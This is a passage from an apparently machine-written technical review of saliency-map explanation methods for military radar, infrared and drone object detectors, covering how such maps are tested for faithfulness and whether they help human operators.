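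Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured that use with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are three regions of the image: clutter $C$, the vehicle or target $T$, and its shadow $S$. If $v$ is the score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible, the contribution of the clutter is

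$$\phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{3}[v(C)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CT)-v(T)] + \tfrac{1}{6}[v(CS)-v(S)] + \tfrac{1}{3}[v(CTS)-v(TS)]$$

Each bracket is the rise in the score when the clutter is added to a particular set of regions. Suppose the score is 9 whenever the vehicle or the clutter is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding only the clutter in a complete image then leaves the score at 9, but the clutter's Shapley value is 3 + 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5, half of the total.

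In eight networks trained on MSTAR, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the contributions, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. These values also depend on what replaces a hidden region. Li and colleagues used random noise.

The researchers traced part of the reliance on clutter to brightness. The ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the ground's differed from class to class but was similar in the training and test images of the same class, so a network could use it to recognise the class. When the researchers varied the ratio at random within the same narrow range for all classes, the contribution of clutter fell. Networks with many parameters still relied on clutter, apparently because they had memorised the texture of the ground.

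Relying on the ground does not lower the score on MSTAR, because the ground in the test images resembles the ground in the training images. It lowers accuracy when the scene changes. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images of civilian vehicles from two simple scenes and tested them in three cluttered ones. A network trained on complete images identified 22.8% of the vehicles in the new scenes, compared with 30.8% for a network trained on the vehicles alone. A network given only the ground identified 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones.

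Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images, the same as Shaya's ordinary network. It scored 79.2% when shown only the ground, about 6 points more than Shaya's network. Two networks with the same benchmark score can differ in how well they use the background.

Training classifiers to ignore changes in the background seems to work better. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) reports that the average Shapley share of clutter across six radar classifiers fell from about 32% before this training to 7% after it.

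### A casualty-triage system

ATRACT is a British research system that uses drone video and body-worn sensors to help medics judge from a distance who is injured. One model, YOLOv12, finds and tracks each person, and a separate network classifies the person's action as an arm injury, a head injury, limping, collapsing, crawling or running. In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to the action classifier, so the maps don't explain how the detector found anyone.

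For head injuries, the map highlighted the hand raised to the head, which is a sensible cue. For arm injuries, it partly highlighted the background. This network also confused arm injuries with collapsing, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether the background caused the confusion. They could have replaced the background in those clips and run the network again.

The data give little support for any broader claim. Healthy cadets acted out the injuries, so the network learned to recognise acted injuries. The best reported accuracy is 85.7%, or six sevenths, and nearly all the others are also multiples of one seventh. This suggests a very small test set, perhaps only seven clips. Grad-CAM was useful here because it revealed a possible weakness that the accuracy figure does not show, but this finding is based on a few example images.

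### Changing synthetic infrared images

Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, went further and used maps to decide how to change a detector's training images. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute in London and the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with real infrared videos of eight types of vehicle, six of them military. They made their maps with SHAP rather than RISE or Grad-CAM. SHAP estimates Shapley values for patches of the image, and the researchers used 1,000 random masks per image to do this.

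The videos show vehicles driving in circles at night, 1,000 to 2,000 metres from the camera. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a random split would put near copies of training images in the test set. Mital and colleagues instead kept the viewing angles for training and testing at least 50 degrees apart. They then used 3D models in a game engine to produce 9,000 synthetic images that included the missing angles.

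The table shows the results for YOLOv8n, a small detector, averaged over four training runs. The measure, mAP50, is average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the classes.

| Training images | mAP50 |
|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0% |
| Real and original synthetic | 94.6% |
| Real and synthetic, with a changed SUV | 95.7% |
| Real and synthetic, with a changed ZSU-23-4 | 95.7% |
| Real and synthetic, with both changes | 96.1% |

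Adding the original synthetic images greatly reduced false detections on the background. In 100 correctly classified images, the average SHAP contribution inside the vehicle's box rose from 39% to 54%. But the detector confused some vehicles with each other more often, particularly SUVs and ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft vehicles with the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier.

To decide what to change, Mital and colleagues reasoned from a simple model of a classifier. Its best weights for telling class $k$ from class $k'$ are proportional to

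$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(x_k)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x_{k'})]$$

where $\phi$ measures how strongly each feature appears in an image. A hot spot with an average strength of 0.8 in one class and 0.7 in the other gets a weight of only 0.1, while a feature with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.5. Developers can therefore strengthen a feature that is unique to one vehicle or weaken one that two vehicles share.

To find these features, the researchers compared average maps for correctly identified SUVs, correctly identified BTR-70s and SUVs that the detector mistook for BTR-70s. The maps of correctly identified SUVs highlighted the rear of the vehicle. The maps of misidentified SUVs highlighted the warm bonnet, which resembled the BTR-70's hot exhaust when the two vehicles faced opposite ways. Mital and colleagues made the surface of the synthetic SUV less reflective, so that its body and rear looked more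 like those in the real images. The number of SUVs mistaken for BTR-70s fell from 57 to 24.

The detector had confused the ZSU-23-4's hot engine with the BTR-70's exhaust, so the researchers darkened the engine in the synthetic images, though this made them less realistic. The change removed almost all the confusion on the side they had studied and reduced it on the vehicle's other side.

The study doesn't establish that the maps were responsible for the final gain of 1.5 points. Mital and colleagues tested the effect of the number of images and the ratio of real to synthetic ones, but they didn't compare changes guided by the maps with unguided ones. Random changes to the surfaces of the same 3D models might also have helped by making the training images more varied. An engineer who knew only that the detector confused the SUV with the BTR-70 might have found the reflective surface without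 a map.

The researchers also seem to have looked for errors in the same test images they later used to measure the improvement. The misidentified SUVs, for example, were at angles of 70 to 75 degrees, which are in the test range. This could make the gain look larger than it would be on new images. A fairer test would use separate images for finding errors and compare changes guided by the maps with unguided changes that take the same amount of work.

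### Comparing maps before and after image degradation

Blur, noise and bad weather can make a detector fail on images it would otherwise handle well. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) degrades test images in controlled steps, and the XAITK-Saliency library provides explanation methods, including D-RISE. A guide in the NRTK documentation uses both to show how a detector's saliency maps change as the image gets worse.

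The example runs a YOLOv11 detector on 25 VisDrone images. It applies five levels of blur and five levels of salt noise, which turns up to half of the pixels white at random. At each level, the code measures average precision and computes D-RISE maps for up to ten detections per image. It then measures how well the hottest area of each map overlaps the labelled box, and whether this overlap rises and falls with the detector's confidence.

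According to the guide, blur barely reduced the detector's confidence for one large object, and the map became more concentrated on it. A little salt noise lowered the confidence sharply and moved the map's hot area towards nearby pedestrians. With more noise, the hot area returned to the large object. However, the published run stopped with a software error before it loaded the detector, so the maps and scores behind these conclusions are missing.

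The settings would produce very rough maps in any case. The example uses 150 masks instead of the 5,000 in the D-RISE paper, which makes the sampling noise nearly six times as large if the other settings stay the same. The grid has only 7 by 7 cells, each measuring 200 by 150 pixels in an image of 1,400 by 1,050 pixels. Even if a hot area the size of one cell were centred on a 40-pixel vehicle, its IoU with the vehicle's box would be only 0.05. The code also appears to scale the fill colour twice, which turns the intended dark grey into a lighter one. These settings may be adequate for a demonstration, but not for deciding whether to deploy a detector.

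The way the example follows an object through the levels is a more serious problem. It pairs each detection with the labelled box that the detection overlaps most, without requiring a minimum overlap. A map that seems to have moved from the object to some pedestrians may therefore explain a different detection. The example also skips any level where it finds no detection for the object, although a tester would most want an explanation there.

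A tester could instead use the object's labelled box and class as the D-RISE target at every level. If the hot area stays on the vehicle while the mask weights fall, the detector probably still relies on the vehicle, but noise has weakened that evidence. If the hot area moves to the road, the detector may depend more on context in poor images. The tester can check this by covering the road and running the detector again.

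## Testing whether a map is faithful to the detector

An edge filter can produce a picture that looks like a saliency map without using a model. It marks abrupt changes in brightness, and a tank in a field has more of these than the grass around it, so the tank stands out. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared such edge pictures with the maps of several widely used explanation methods and found them strikingly similar. They warn of confirmation bias. A person who expects the turret to matter may accept a map that traces the turret's outline, whatever the model used.

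Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so researchers can't find such errors by comparing a map with the correct one. In work sponsored by the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, 2019) first tried to generate images with known correct maps. This forced them to use very simple models, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. Meeting the proposed mathematical requirements doesn't show that a map is faithful either, because a useless map that gives every pixel the same value satisfies several of them. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, which can also mislead.

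### The pointing game

Suppose a detector finds boats by their wakes. The pointing game counts a faithful map as a miss, because it peaks on the white water behind the hull, and counts a map that wrongly peaks on the hull as a hit. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge in the D-RISE paper that such scores assume the model uses only the object, not its context. The detector they trained on planted markers violates that assumption.

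A map can also score well without containing any information about how the detector made its prediction. An explanation method for detectors is usually given the predicted box, so it could just mark the centre of that box. If the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the labelled box, its centre must lie inside the labelled box. If the centre were outside, the labelled box would lie entirely to the left, to the right, above or below it, and could cover at most half of the predicted box, so the IoU could not exceed 0.5. A map that marks only the centre would therefore score 100% on all detections that pass the usual threshold. The Gaussian mask gives G-CAME a similar advantage.

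The pointing game is still useful for checking whether a map singles out one object among several. RISE's score of 1% on individual batteries was good evidence that its maps did not explain the chosen battery. A low score in such a scene is more informative than a high one. The test also becomes fair when researchers know where the evidence is, as they did for the network whose lower rows Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected.

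### Images the model has never seen

Deletion and insertion do not need a labelled object. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduces a masking method, describes them as "unbiased by human assumptions" because they compare the map only with changes in the model's output. However, they feed the model images with missing parts, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) points out that models have not learned to interpret missing or replaced pixels. The model's score may fall because the test removed evidence, or because the image no longer resembles the training data.

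*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows this by removing pixels in random order. At first, the model's score fell faster than when pixels were removed in order of claimed importance. A random order contains no information about importance, so the scattered holes must have caused much of the drop. This supports the suspicion that plain gradients nearly matched D-RISE on deletion because their maps are scattered. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), most methods did no better on deletion than a random mask.

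One remedy is to compare every map with random removal, as *EvalAttAI* does. A deletion score of 0.31 is good if random removal gives 0.60, but means little if random removal gives 0.33. The D-RISE paper's table of deletion scores has no random baseline, so readers can't make this comparison.

Another remedy is to fill the holes more naturally. *Poly-CAM* (2022) fills them from a blurred copy of the image, as many studies do, but *IBO* (2024), which studies microscope images of tissue, objects that blurring obscures information without removing it. A fill drawn from the image's own range of brightness values looks more realistic than a single average value, but it can still leave artefacts. *IBO* instead uses inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible content. For military images, that model would need to suit the sensor, and it might add a new vehicle in the gap.

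The shape of the removed region can also reveal the object's class, since a truck-shaped patch of grey still looks like a truck. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) tries to prevent this by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. A second model, trained to detect the replaced pixels, did much worse with this fill than with a fixed one. In tests of eight explanation methods on small photographs from CIFAR-10, the new fill made the results of different evaluation procedures more consistent.

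Another procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels that the maps rank as most important from all the training images and trains a new model on the result. Because the new model was trained on images with missing pixels, a large drop in accuracy suggests that the maps found important ones. As Tomsett and colleagues note, ROAR needs a great deal of computation and can't assess the map of a single image. The new model may also learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. Shaya's networks, for example, learned to use the ground once the vehicles were gone. ROAR therefore measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, which can include information that the original model didn't use.

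Retraining may no longer be necessary. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* reports that its way of filling in removed pixels gives results close to those obtained with retraining. The paper does not test this on detectors or on infrared or radar images.

### Rankings that depend on the fill

Tomsett and colleagues examined how reliable such scores are. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and compared four explanation methods with an edge filter on 10,000 test images. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels with the dataset's average colour or with random colours.

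The choice of replacement colour changed the ranking. When the researchers removed the most important pixels first, as in the deletion test, gradient times input (each pixel's gradient multiplied by its value) did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the edge filter beat all the explanation methods, although it doesn't use the classifier. The filter gives low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the classifier needs.

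The rankings also changed from image to image. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge filter, which had consistently ranked low. A method with the best average score may therefore not give the best map for the particular frame an analyst is examining.

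These results come from one small classifier, and the study included neither RISE nor Grad-CAM. Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that the scores can be unreliable, but don't claim that they always are. However, the radar tests by Zhu and colleagues show the same problem with both methods, since Grad-CAM scored better with noise and RISE scored better with blur.

Insertion scores are also sensitive to the choice of starting image. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, switching from a blurred to a grey starting image lowered one method's score from 0.44 to 0.30 and raised another's from 0.85 to 0.92. Brunke and colleagues add that the amounts of blur used in earlier studies can leave the class probability well above zero, so the insertion test starts from an image that the model still partly recognises. They used a stronger blur, which brought the probability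 close to zero.

The sensible response is to compute the scores with at least two fills and accept only differences that appear with both. Tomsett and colleagues also recommend using several metrics, which requires some care because their metrics often disagreed. For example, the correlation between the score for removing the most important pixels first and the score for removing the least important first ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method.

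### Do the tests favour masking methods?

The deletion and insertion tests hide parts of an image, as RISE does. *Believe The HiPe* acknowledges that its own method should do well on these tests because it also uses masking.

The earlier truck example with four cells shows how similar RISE and the insertion test are. RISE ranks the cab first and the cargo bed second. The insertion test then starts with nothing visible and adds one cell at a time, using five of the 16 possible masks. Covert and colleagues explain that each value in a RISE map is the average output when that part of the image is visible, so an exact map already includes the scores for the four test masks that show at least one cell. With real images, RISE's random masks rarely match those of the test, but both methods still measure the detector's response to partly hidden images.

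For detectors, the test can resemble the method even more closely, because Petsiuk and colleagues use the same similarity score in both D-RISE and the tests.

The best defence of these tests is that faithfulness partly means predicting what happens when evidence disappears, so a method that measures this directly should score well. Masking methods also don't always score best. ODAM, which uses gradients, had a better insertion score than D-RISE on COCO photographs. This defence is reasonable for large differences in score, but it doesn't justify an advantage that comes from using the same fill in the method and the test.

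*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control for methods that depend on a network's internals, such as Grad-CAM. If such a method scores higher than RISE, the paper attributes the advantage to the method's fit with the network. If RISE scores at least as high, the paper concludes that access to the internals adds no faithfulness. RISE may score well partly because it resembles the test, which weakens the second conclusion and would make a higher score for Grad-CAM more convincing.

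### The ODExAI benchmark

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) combines several tests in one benchmark for explanations of detectors. It measures localization with the pointing game and the share of heat inside the labelled box, and faithfulness with insertion, deletion and the difference between the two. It also measures complexity, using running time and sparsity, which is a map's highest value divided by its average.

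A "toy experiment" compared D-CLOSE, G-CAME and D-RISE using two detectors and two sets of everyday photographs. The table shows the results on COCO.

| Detector and method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Pointing game | Heat in box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX, D-CLOSE | 0.908 | 0.027 | 0.881 | 87.9% | 35.5% | 70 |
| YOLOX, G-CAME | 0.703 | 0.059 | 0.644 | 94.3% | 67.2% | 0.4 |
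| YOLOX, D-RISE | 0.812 | 0.043 | 0.769 | 86.6% | 18.5% | 99 |
| Faster R-CNN, D-CLOSE | 0.912 | 0.049 | 0.863 | 88.5% | 36.1% | 71 |
| Faster R-CNN, G-CAME | 0.718 | 0.169 | 0.549 | 96.1% | 70.1% | 0.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, D-RISE | 0.867 | 0.152 | 0.715 | 84.1% | 20.7% | 99 |

G-CAME came first in localization and last in faithfulness with both detectors, and the same happened on PASCAL VOC. Someone who chose a method by its pointing game score would pick the one that did worst when pixels were removed. G-CAME was also more than 100 times faster than the others. The two more faithful methods both work by masking, so the tests may exaggerate their lead, but the gap in insertion scores is large.

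D-CLOSE had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores in all four combinations of detector and dataset, although the paper's text mentions only three. For YOLOX on PASCAL VOC, it barely led D-RISE, at 0.676 against 0.672, and D-RISE had the better deletion score.

The benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues may not be independent evidence for D-CLOSE. Its insertion scores, deletion scores and running times for D-CLOSE and D-RISE with YOLOX on COCO match those Truong and colleagues published when they introduced D-CLOSE. But Truong and colleagues used 4,000 and 5,000 masks for the two methods, while Nguyen and colleagues report using 2,000 for each, which should have shortened the running times considerably. Either the benchmark repeats the earlier figures or its description of the masks is wrong.

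The sparsity results also look odd. For YOLOX on COCO, G-CAME scored 2.8 and D-CLOSE 25, which would make G-CAME's maps more diffuse. A value of 2.8 means the average heat per pixel is more than a third of the map's maximum. If a single map had that sparsity and 67% of its heat inside the box, the box would have to cover about a quarter of the image. The averages could combine very different maps, but they don't describe a typical map of a small object.

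### Randomizing the weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that need neither labelled objects nor missing pixels. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones. If a map stays the same, it can't explain what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps, starting at the output and continuing until no learned weights remained. They also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others intact.

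The second test keeps the images but randomly shuffles their labels. The researchers trained small networks on the shuffled data until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. In a military dataset shuffled this way, a picture of a truck or a field might be labelled "tank". A method that gives the same map for a network trained on shuffled labels and a properly trained one can't explain how the second network distinguishes tanks from trucks.

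Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the model had been trained on random labels. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so a user who chooses it for a clearer map gets detail from a method that failed the tests.

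A network with one layer shows how edges can appear in a map even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose it slides a 3 by 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area all nine values of $a$ are the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge some of them differ, so the edge stands out even if the weights are random.

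Some methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from black, then multiplies the sum by the pixel values. After several steps of randomization, its map still showed the outline of a bird, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. Someone who looked only at the outline could have mistaken the map for an explanation of the trained network.

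Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure used to compare the maps. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and patterns. For Inception v3, SSIM stayed about as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed, probably because Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid into a smooth map, and two smooth maps can have a high SSIM even if their peaks differ.

Passing the tests doesn't establish that a map is right. Grad-CAM passed them, but on a network built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, it highlighted a part of the image that could not affect the output. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass, because new weights would produce new noise.

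Given the weaknesses of numerical tests, *Poly-CAM* instead calls visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing methods. Looking at maps can reveal blank areas or grid patterns, but it can't establish faithfulness, because the edge filter also produces convincing pictures without using any model.

### Why the task affects the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method can fail the weight test because of the images it is tested on. MNIST, one of the datasets in the original study, contains handwritten digits on a plain background. A trained network should use the digit, and an untrained one also responds to it because there is nothing else in the image. The maps for the two networks may then look alike even if both are correct.

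They propose averaging the difference over several tasks that could use the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x;M')$ is the map from an untrained network. The last factor is the probability of the task given the image. If one task is to name the digit and another is to decide whether its lower half is missing, a method may produce the same map from both networks for the first task and clearly different maps for the second.

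Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed in this new setting. Yona and Greenfeld also added rectangles and circles to some digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. The maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to identify. In a third experiment, they joined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's map highlighted both objects.

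These results weaken the case against guided backpropagation, but they don't make it a safe choice. A method can pass the revised test if its maps change on just one suitable task, and Yona and Greenfeld concede that this condition may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Guided backpropagation's failure on the original test still matters to someone who wants to explain a model's predictions on ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, which had passed the original test.

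MSTAR images resemble the digits in this respect because each shows one vehicle in the centre. A randomization test on them could fail a method because it highlights the vehicle both before and after randomization. Scenes with several kinds of vehicle, where the detector must find only one kind, would make a better test.

### Randomization tests on detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They used Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO, and made maps for the class and for the box coordinates. The four explanation methods were guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a version of each with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. They tested neither RISE nor Grad-CAM.

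For 15 images, they randomized the weights step by step and judged the maps by eye. They added or deducted a point on each of six criteria, such as whether the map's texture changed or the map traced edges. A method that succeeded on any criterion received another point, so the maximum score was 7.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | with SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
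| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The averages support this, ranging from 3 to 7 across detectors but only from 4.3 to 5.7 across methods. With Faster R-CNN, however, the choice of method made a difference of 4 points.

The difference between detectors arises partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU layers. Without them, guided backpropagation gives roughly the same maps as plain gradients, which had already passed testing on classifiers. The same method can therefore involve different calculations in different detectors, so a user can't assume that a method tested on one will work on another.

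The result for Faster R-CNN is unclear. After randomization, its maps showed a checkerboard pattern, and their SSIM with the original maps was high. Padmanabhan and colleagues say this agrees with the low visual ratings, since both suggest that the maps barely changed. But they also say that the centre of the pattern had moved across the image, so the similar texture may have hidden a real change in position. They write in one passage that all the methods passed, but in their captions and conclusion that Faster R-CNN failed. The study used only 15 images and set no fixed threshold for passing, so we can't tell from it which statement is right.

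For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used an SSD detector and sonar images of underwater rubbish. They trained one copy on random classes and distorted boxes until it reached 80% average precision on its training images. All the methods passed, though for some objects only the texture and strength of the map changed. They therefore recommend testing each class separately. A method might react to the weights and labels for trucks but not for tanks.

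Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight test on their own method, D-RISE, and report that random weights made the maps unintelligible. They give no figures and don't mention a label test. The result is reassuring but expected, because a detector with random weights is unlikely to produce a box that matches the target in both position and class. Nearly all the masks therefore get low weights, and the map is mostly sampling noise. Training a detector on shuffled labels would be a harder test of D-RISE, because that detector would still produce confident boxes.

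### Do two runs give the same map?

Because RISE and D-RISE use random masks, their maps can change with the random seed. In the original RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues take the small variation in their average scores over three runs as a sign of robustness. But averaging over many images hides variation in the individual maps. Their average deletion score for ResNet50 varied by about 0.0005. If it covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and the noise was independent between them, the score of a single image could still vary by about

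$$0.0005 \times \sqrt{50{,}000} \approx 0.11$$

which is as large as the average score itself. The real variation may be much smaller, especially if the images shared their masks, but the published figure can't rule it out.

Brunke and colleagues compared the maps themselves, and most failed their criterion for agreement. Even for a dog photograph whose maps eventually agreed, some pairs of runs still failed after 8,000 masks, the number used in the original RISE paper.

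Comparing a map with an earlier stage of the same run is misleading because the two share masks. In *GeoXplain*, a measure of consistency within a run reached 1.00 with 1,024 masks, while maps from independent runs had a correlation of only 0.68. Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback because the software then returns the same map every time, including the same noise.

A user can estimate repeatability without running the detector again. After a D-RISE run with 5,000 masks, one can build a separate map from each half of the masks and calculate the correlation $r$ between the two. A standard formula from psychological testing then estimates how well the full map would match another full map:

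$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the halves have a correlation of 0.6, the expected correlation between two full maps is 0.75. For a small vehicle, it is better to calculate the correlation only in and around the box, because a large empty background can dominate the result.

Grad-CAM doesn't have this problem, but it repeats any error caused by averaging the gradients. Repeatability also doesn't protect against tampering. Adebayo and colleagues note earlier research showing that someone can alter a map without changing the model's prediction.

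## Whether the maps help human operators

A map can be faithful to a detector and still be useless to the operator, the person who must accept, reject or act on a detection. Experiments with people have measured four outcomes: whether participants prefer one map to another, and whether a map increases their trust in the system, helps them predict what the system will do, or improves their decisions. Operators need to make better decisions, which the other three outcomes don't guarantee.

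Suppose a detector presents 100 detections, of which 80 are correct and 20 are false. Without maps, an operator accepts 70 of the correct detections and rejects 12 of the false ones, making 82 right decisions. With maps, the operator accepts 76 correct detections and rejects 6 false ones, which again makes 82. The operator now accepts 90 detections instead of 78, which a researcher could report as greater trust. But the operator makes no more right decisions than before and acts on 14 false detections instead of 8, which is an increase in overreliance (accepting a system's output when it is wrong).

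In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of user studies, Müller (2024) notes that people often rate explanations favourably without performing any better, and can perform worse with the method they rate higher. For example, the online workers who found Grad-CAM's maps smoother and more focused than HiResCAM's preferred the less faithful method.

### The human studies of Grad-CAM and D-RISE

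Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies of Grad-CAM with online workers. In one, 43 workers looked at explanations of photographs containing two labelled classes and said which class each explanation was for. They were right in 61.2% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right half the time, so even Guided Grad-CAM often left the workers unsure.

In the other study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG16. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers recognised the better network even though Selvaraju and colleagues had chosen only images that both networks classified correctly.

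Petsiuk and colleagues had 32 crowd workers compare D-RISE maps from a stronger and a weaker detector for 242 objects. The workers favoured the stronger detector's maps in 50.2% of responses and the weaker detector's in 27.4%. When they favoured either detector, they chose the stronger one about 65% of the time.

These results could matter to someone choosing between two models, but an operator usually has only one detector and needs to decide whether to believe a particular detection. The results don't measure that decision, because no worker had to judge whether a prediction was right. The Grad-CAM trust study left out every wrong prediction, so it can't show whether the explanations help people notice errors. The workers may also have favoured whichever map covered the object more neatly, and a poor detector can produce neat maps too.

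Both Grad-CAM studies used Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain heatmap that most software produces. Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomization test, so an image that barely depends on what a model has learned can increase people's trust in that model.

### What 68 user studies found

Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications that measured how people performed a task with saliency maps. Of these, 47 included a control condition with no explanation. Among those 47, 55.3% found that the maps improved performance, 29.8% found that they worsened it, and 70.2% found null effects. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions, so they don't mean that maps helped in more than half of all comparisons.

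The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias or fault in the model | Helped in most studies |
| Learning how the model correctly separates two similar classes | Helped |
| Understanding why the model confuses two similar classes | Didn't help, and sometimes harmed |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult images, including medical and sonar images | Usually no benefit |
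| Learning to classify, with maps as feedback during training | Helped in a later test |

Müller attributes this pattern to what a map contains. A map shows which parts of the image the model used but not how it interpreted them, so it helps when knowing the location is enough to solve the task. For example, a hot spot on a watermark reveals that the detector relies on the watermark, but a hot spot on a tank's hull does little to explain why the detector mistook that tank for another with a similar hull.

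Maps can help people find faults in a model, which is consistent with how developers have used them on aerial and infrared images. But in two experiments, participants who saw maps didn't completely reject a biased model, although they were less willing to recommend it for sale. Professional developers also sometimes stopped looking for faults once they had found a plausible one in a few images.

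In the learning experiments, maps showed learners which details separate similar butterflies, birds or eye diseases, and the learners classified images more accurately afterwards. Outside live operations, maps might help trainee analysts learn to tell armoured vehicles apart in the same way. The model would have to rely on details that distinguish the vehicles. If it relied on the ground around them instead, trainees could learn to look at the wrong features.

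The maps' usefulness also depended on whether the model was right. They helped people judge the model mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the prediction was right. An operator reviewing detections has to judge both, so neither result applies directly. Müller concedes that the two kinds of task are hard to tell apart.

Map quality made surprisingly little difference. In one study, people estimated the age of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. This doesn't show that quality never matters, because participants who don't benefit from a good map have no benefit to lose when it gets worse. But it does mean that a better deletion or insertion score is weak evidence that a map will help anyone. Several studies compared such scores directly with human performance and found that the two typically didn't match.

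The evidence has other gaps. At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople as participants, 8.8% used experts in the field the images came from, and only 52.9% reported statistical tests. Grad-CAM appeared in 57.4% of the studies, and RISE was not among the four most common methods. Müller also excluded studies in which people used maps to search for targets, the task closest to an operator's, because their designs didn't separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the model's prediction. The review therefore doesn't show whether maps help with target search.

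### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Experimenters can test this understanding by showing people some of the model's predictions, with or without maps, and asking what it will output for new images. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues that used this task with different models and images. Maps improved people's predictions for a biased model and for one that correctly separated two very similar kinds of leaf, but not for one that often confused similar classes, such as two species of fox.

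Shen and Huang asked people to guess which wrong label a classifier had given to an image. Participants who saw maps guessed less accurately than those who didn't. The maps reduced accuracy most when the classifier had confused things that look alike or had relied on a background that often accompanies another class. They made no difference when the label in the dataset was wrong.

For detectors, the closest evidence is Zhao and Chan's crowd-scene test, but it measures only whether people can tell from a map which object the detector found. Operators already know that from the bounding box, so a high score doesn't show whether the maps would help them catch more errors.

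People tend to assume that images they find easy are also easy for a model, and maps can correct this misjudgement. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, which Müller also reviews, maps helped participants recognise when a model had misclassified a familiar object, but made them worse at predicting the model's correct answers. An operator with the same tendency would catch more false detections but also reject more true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

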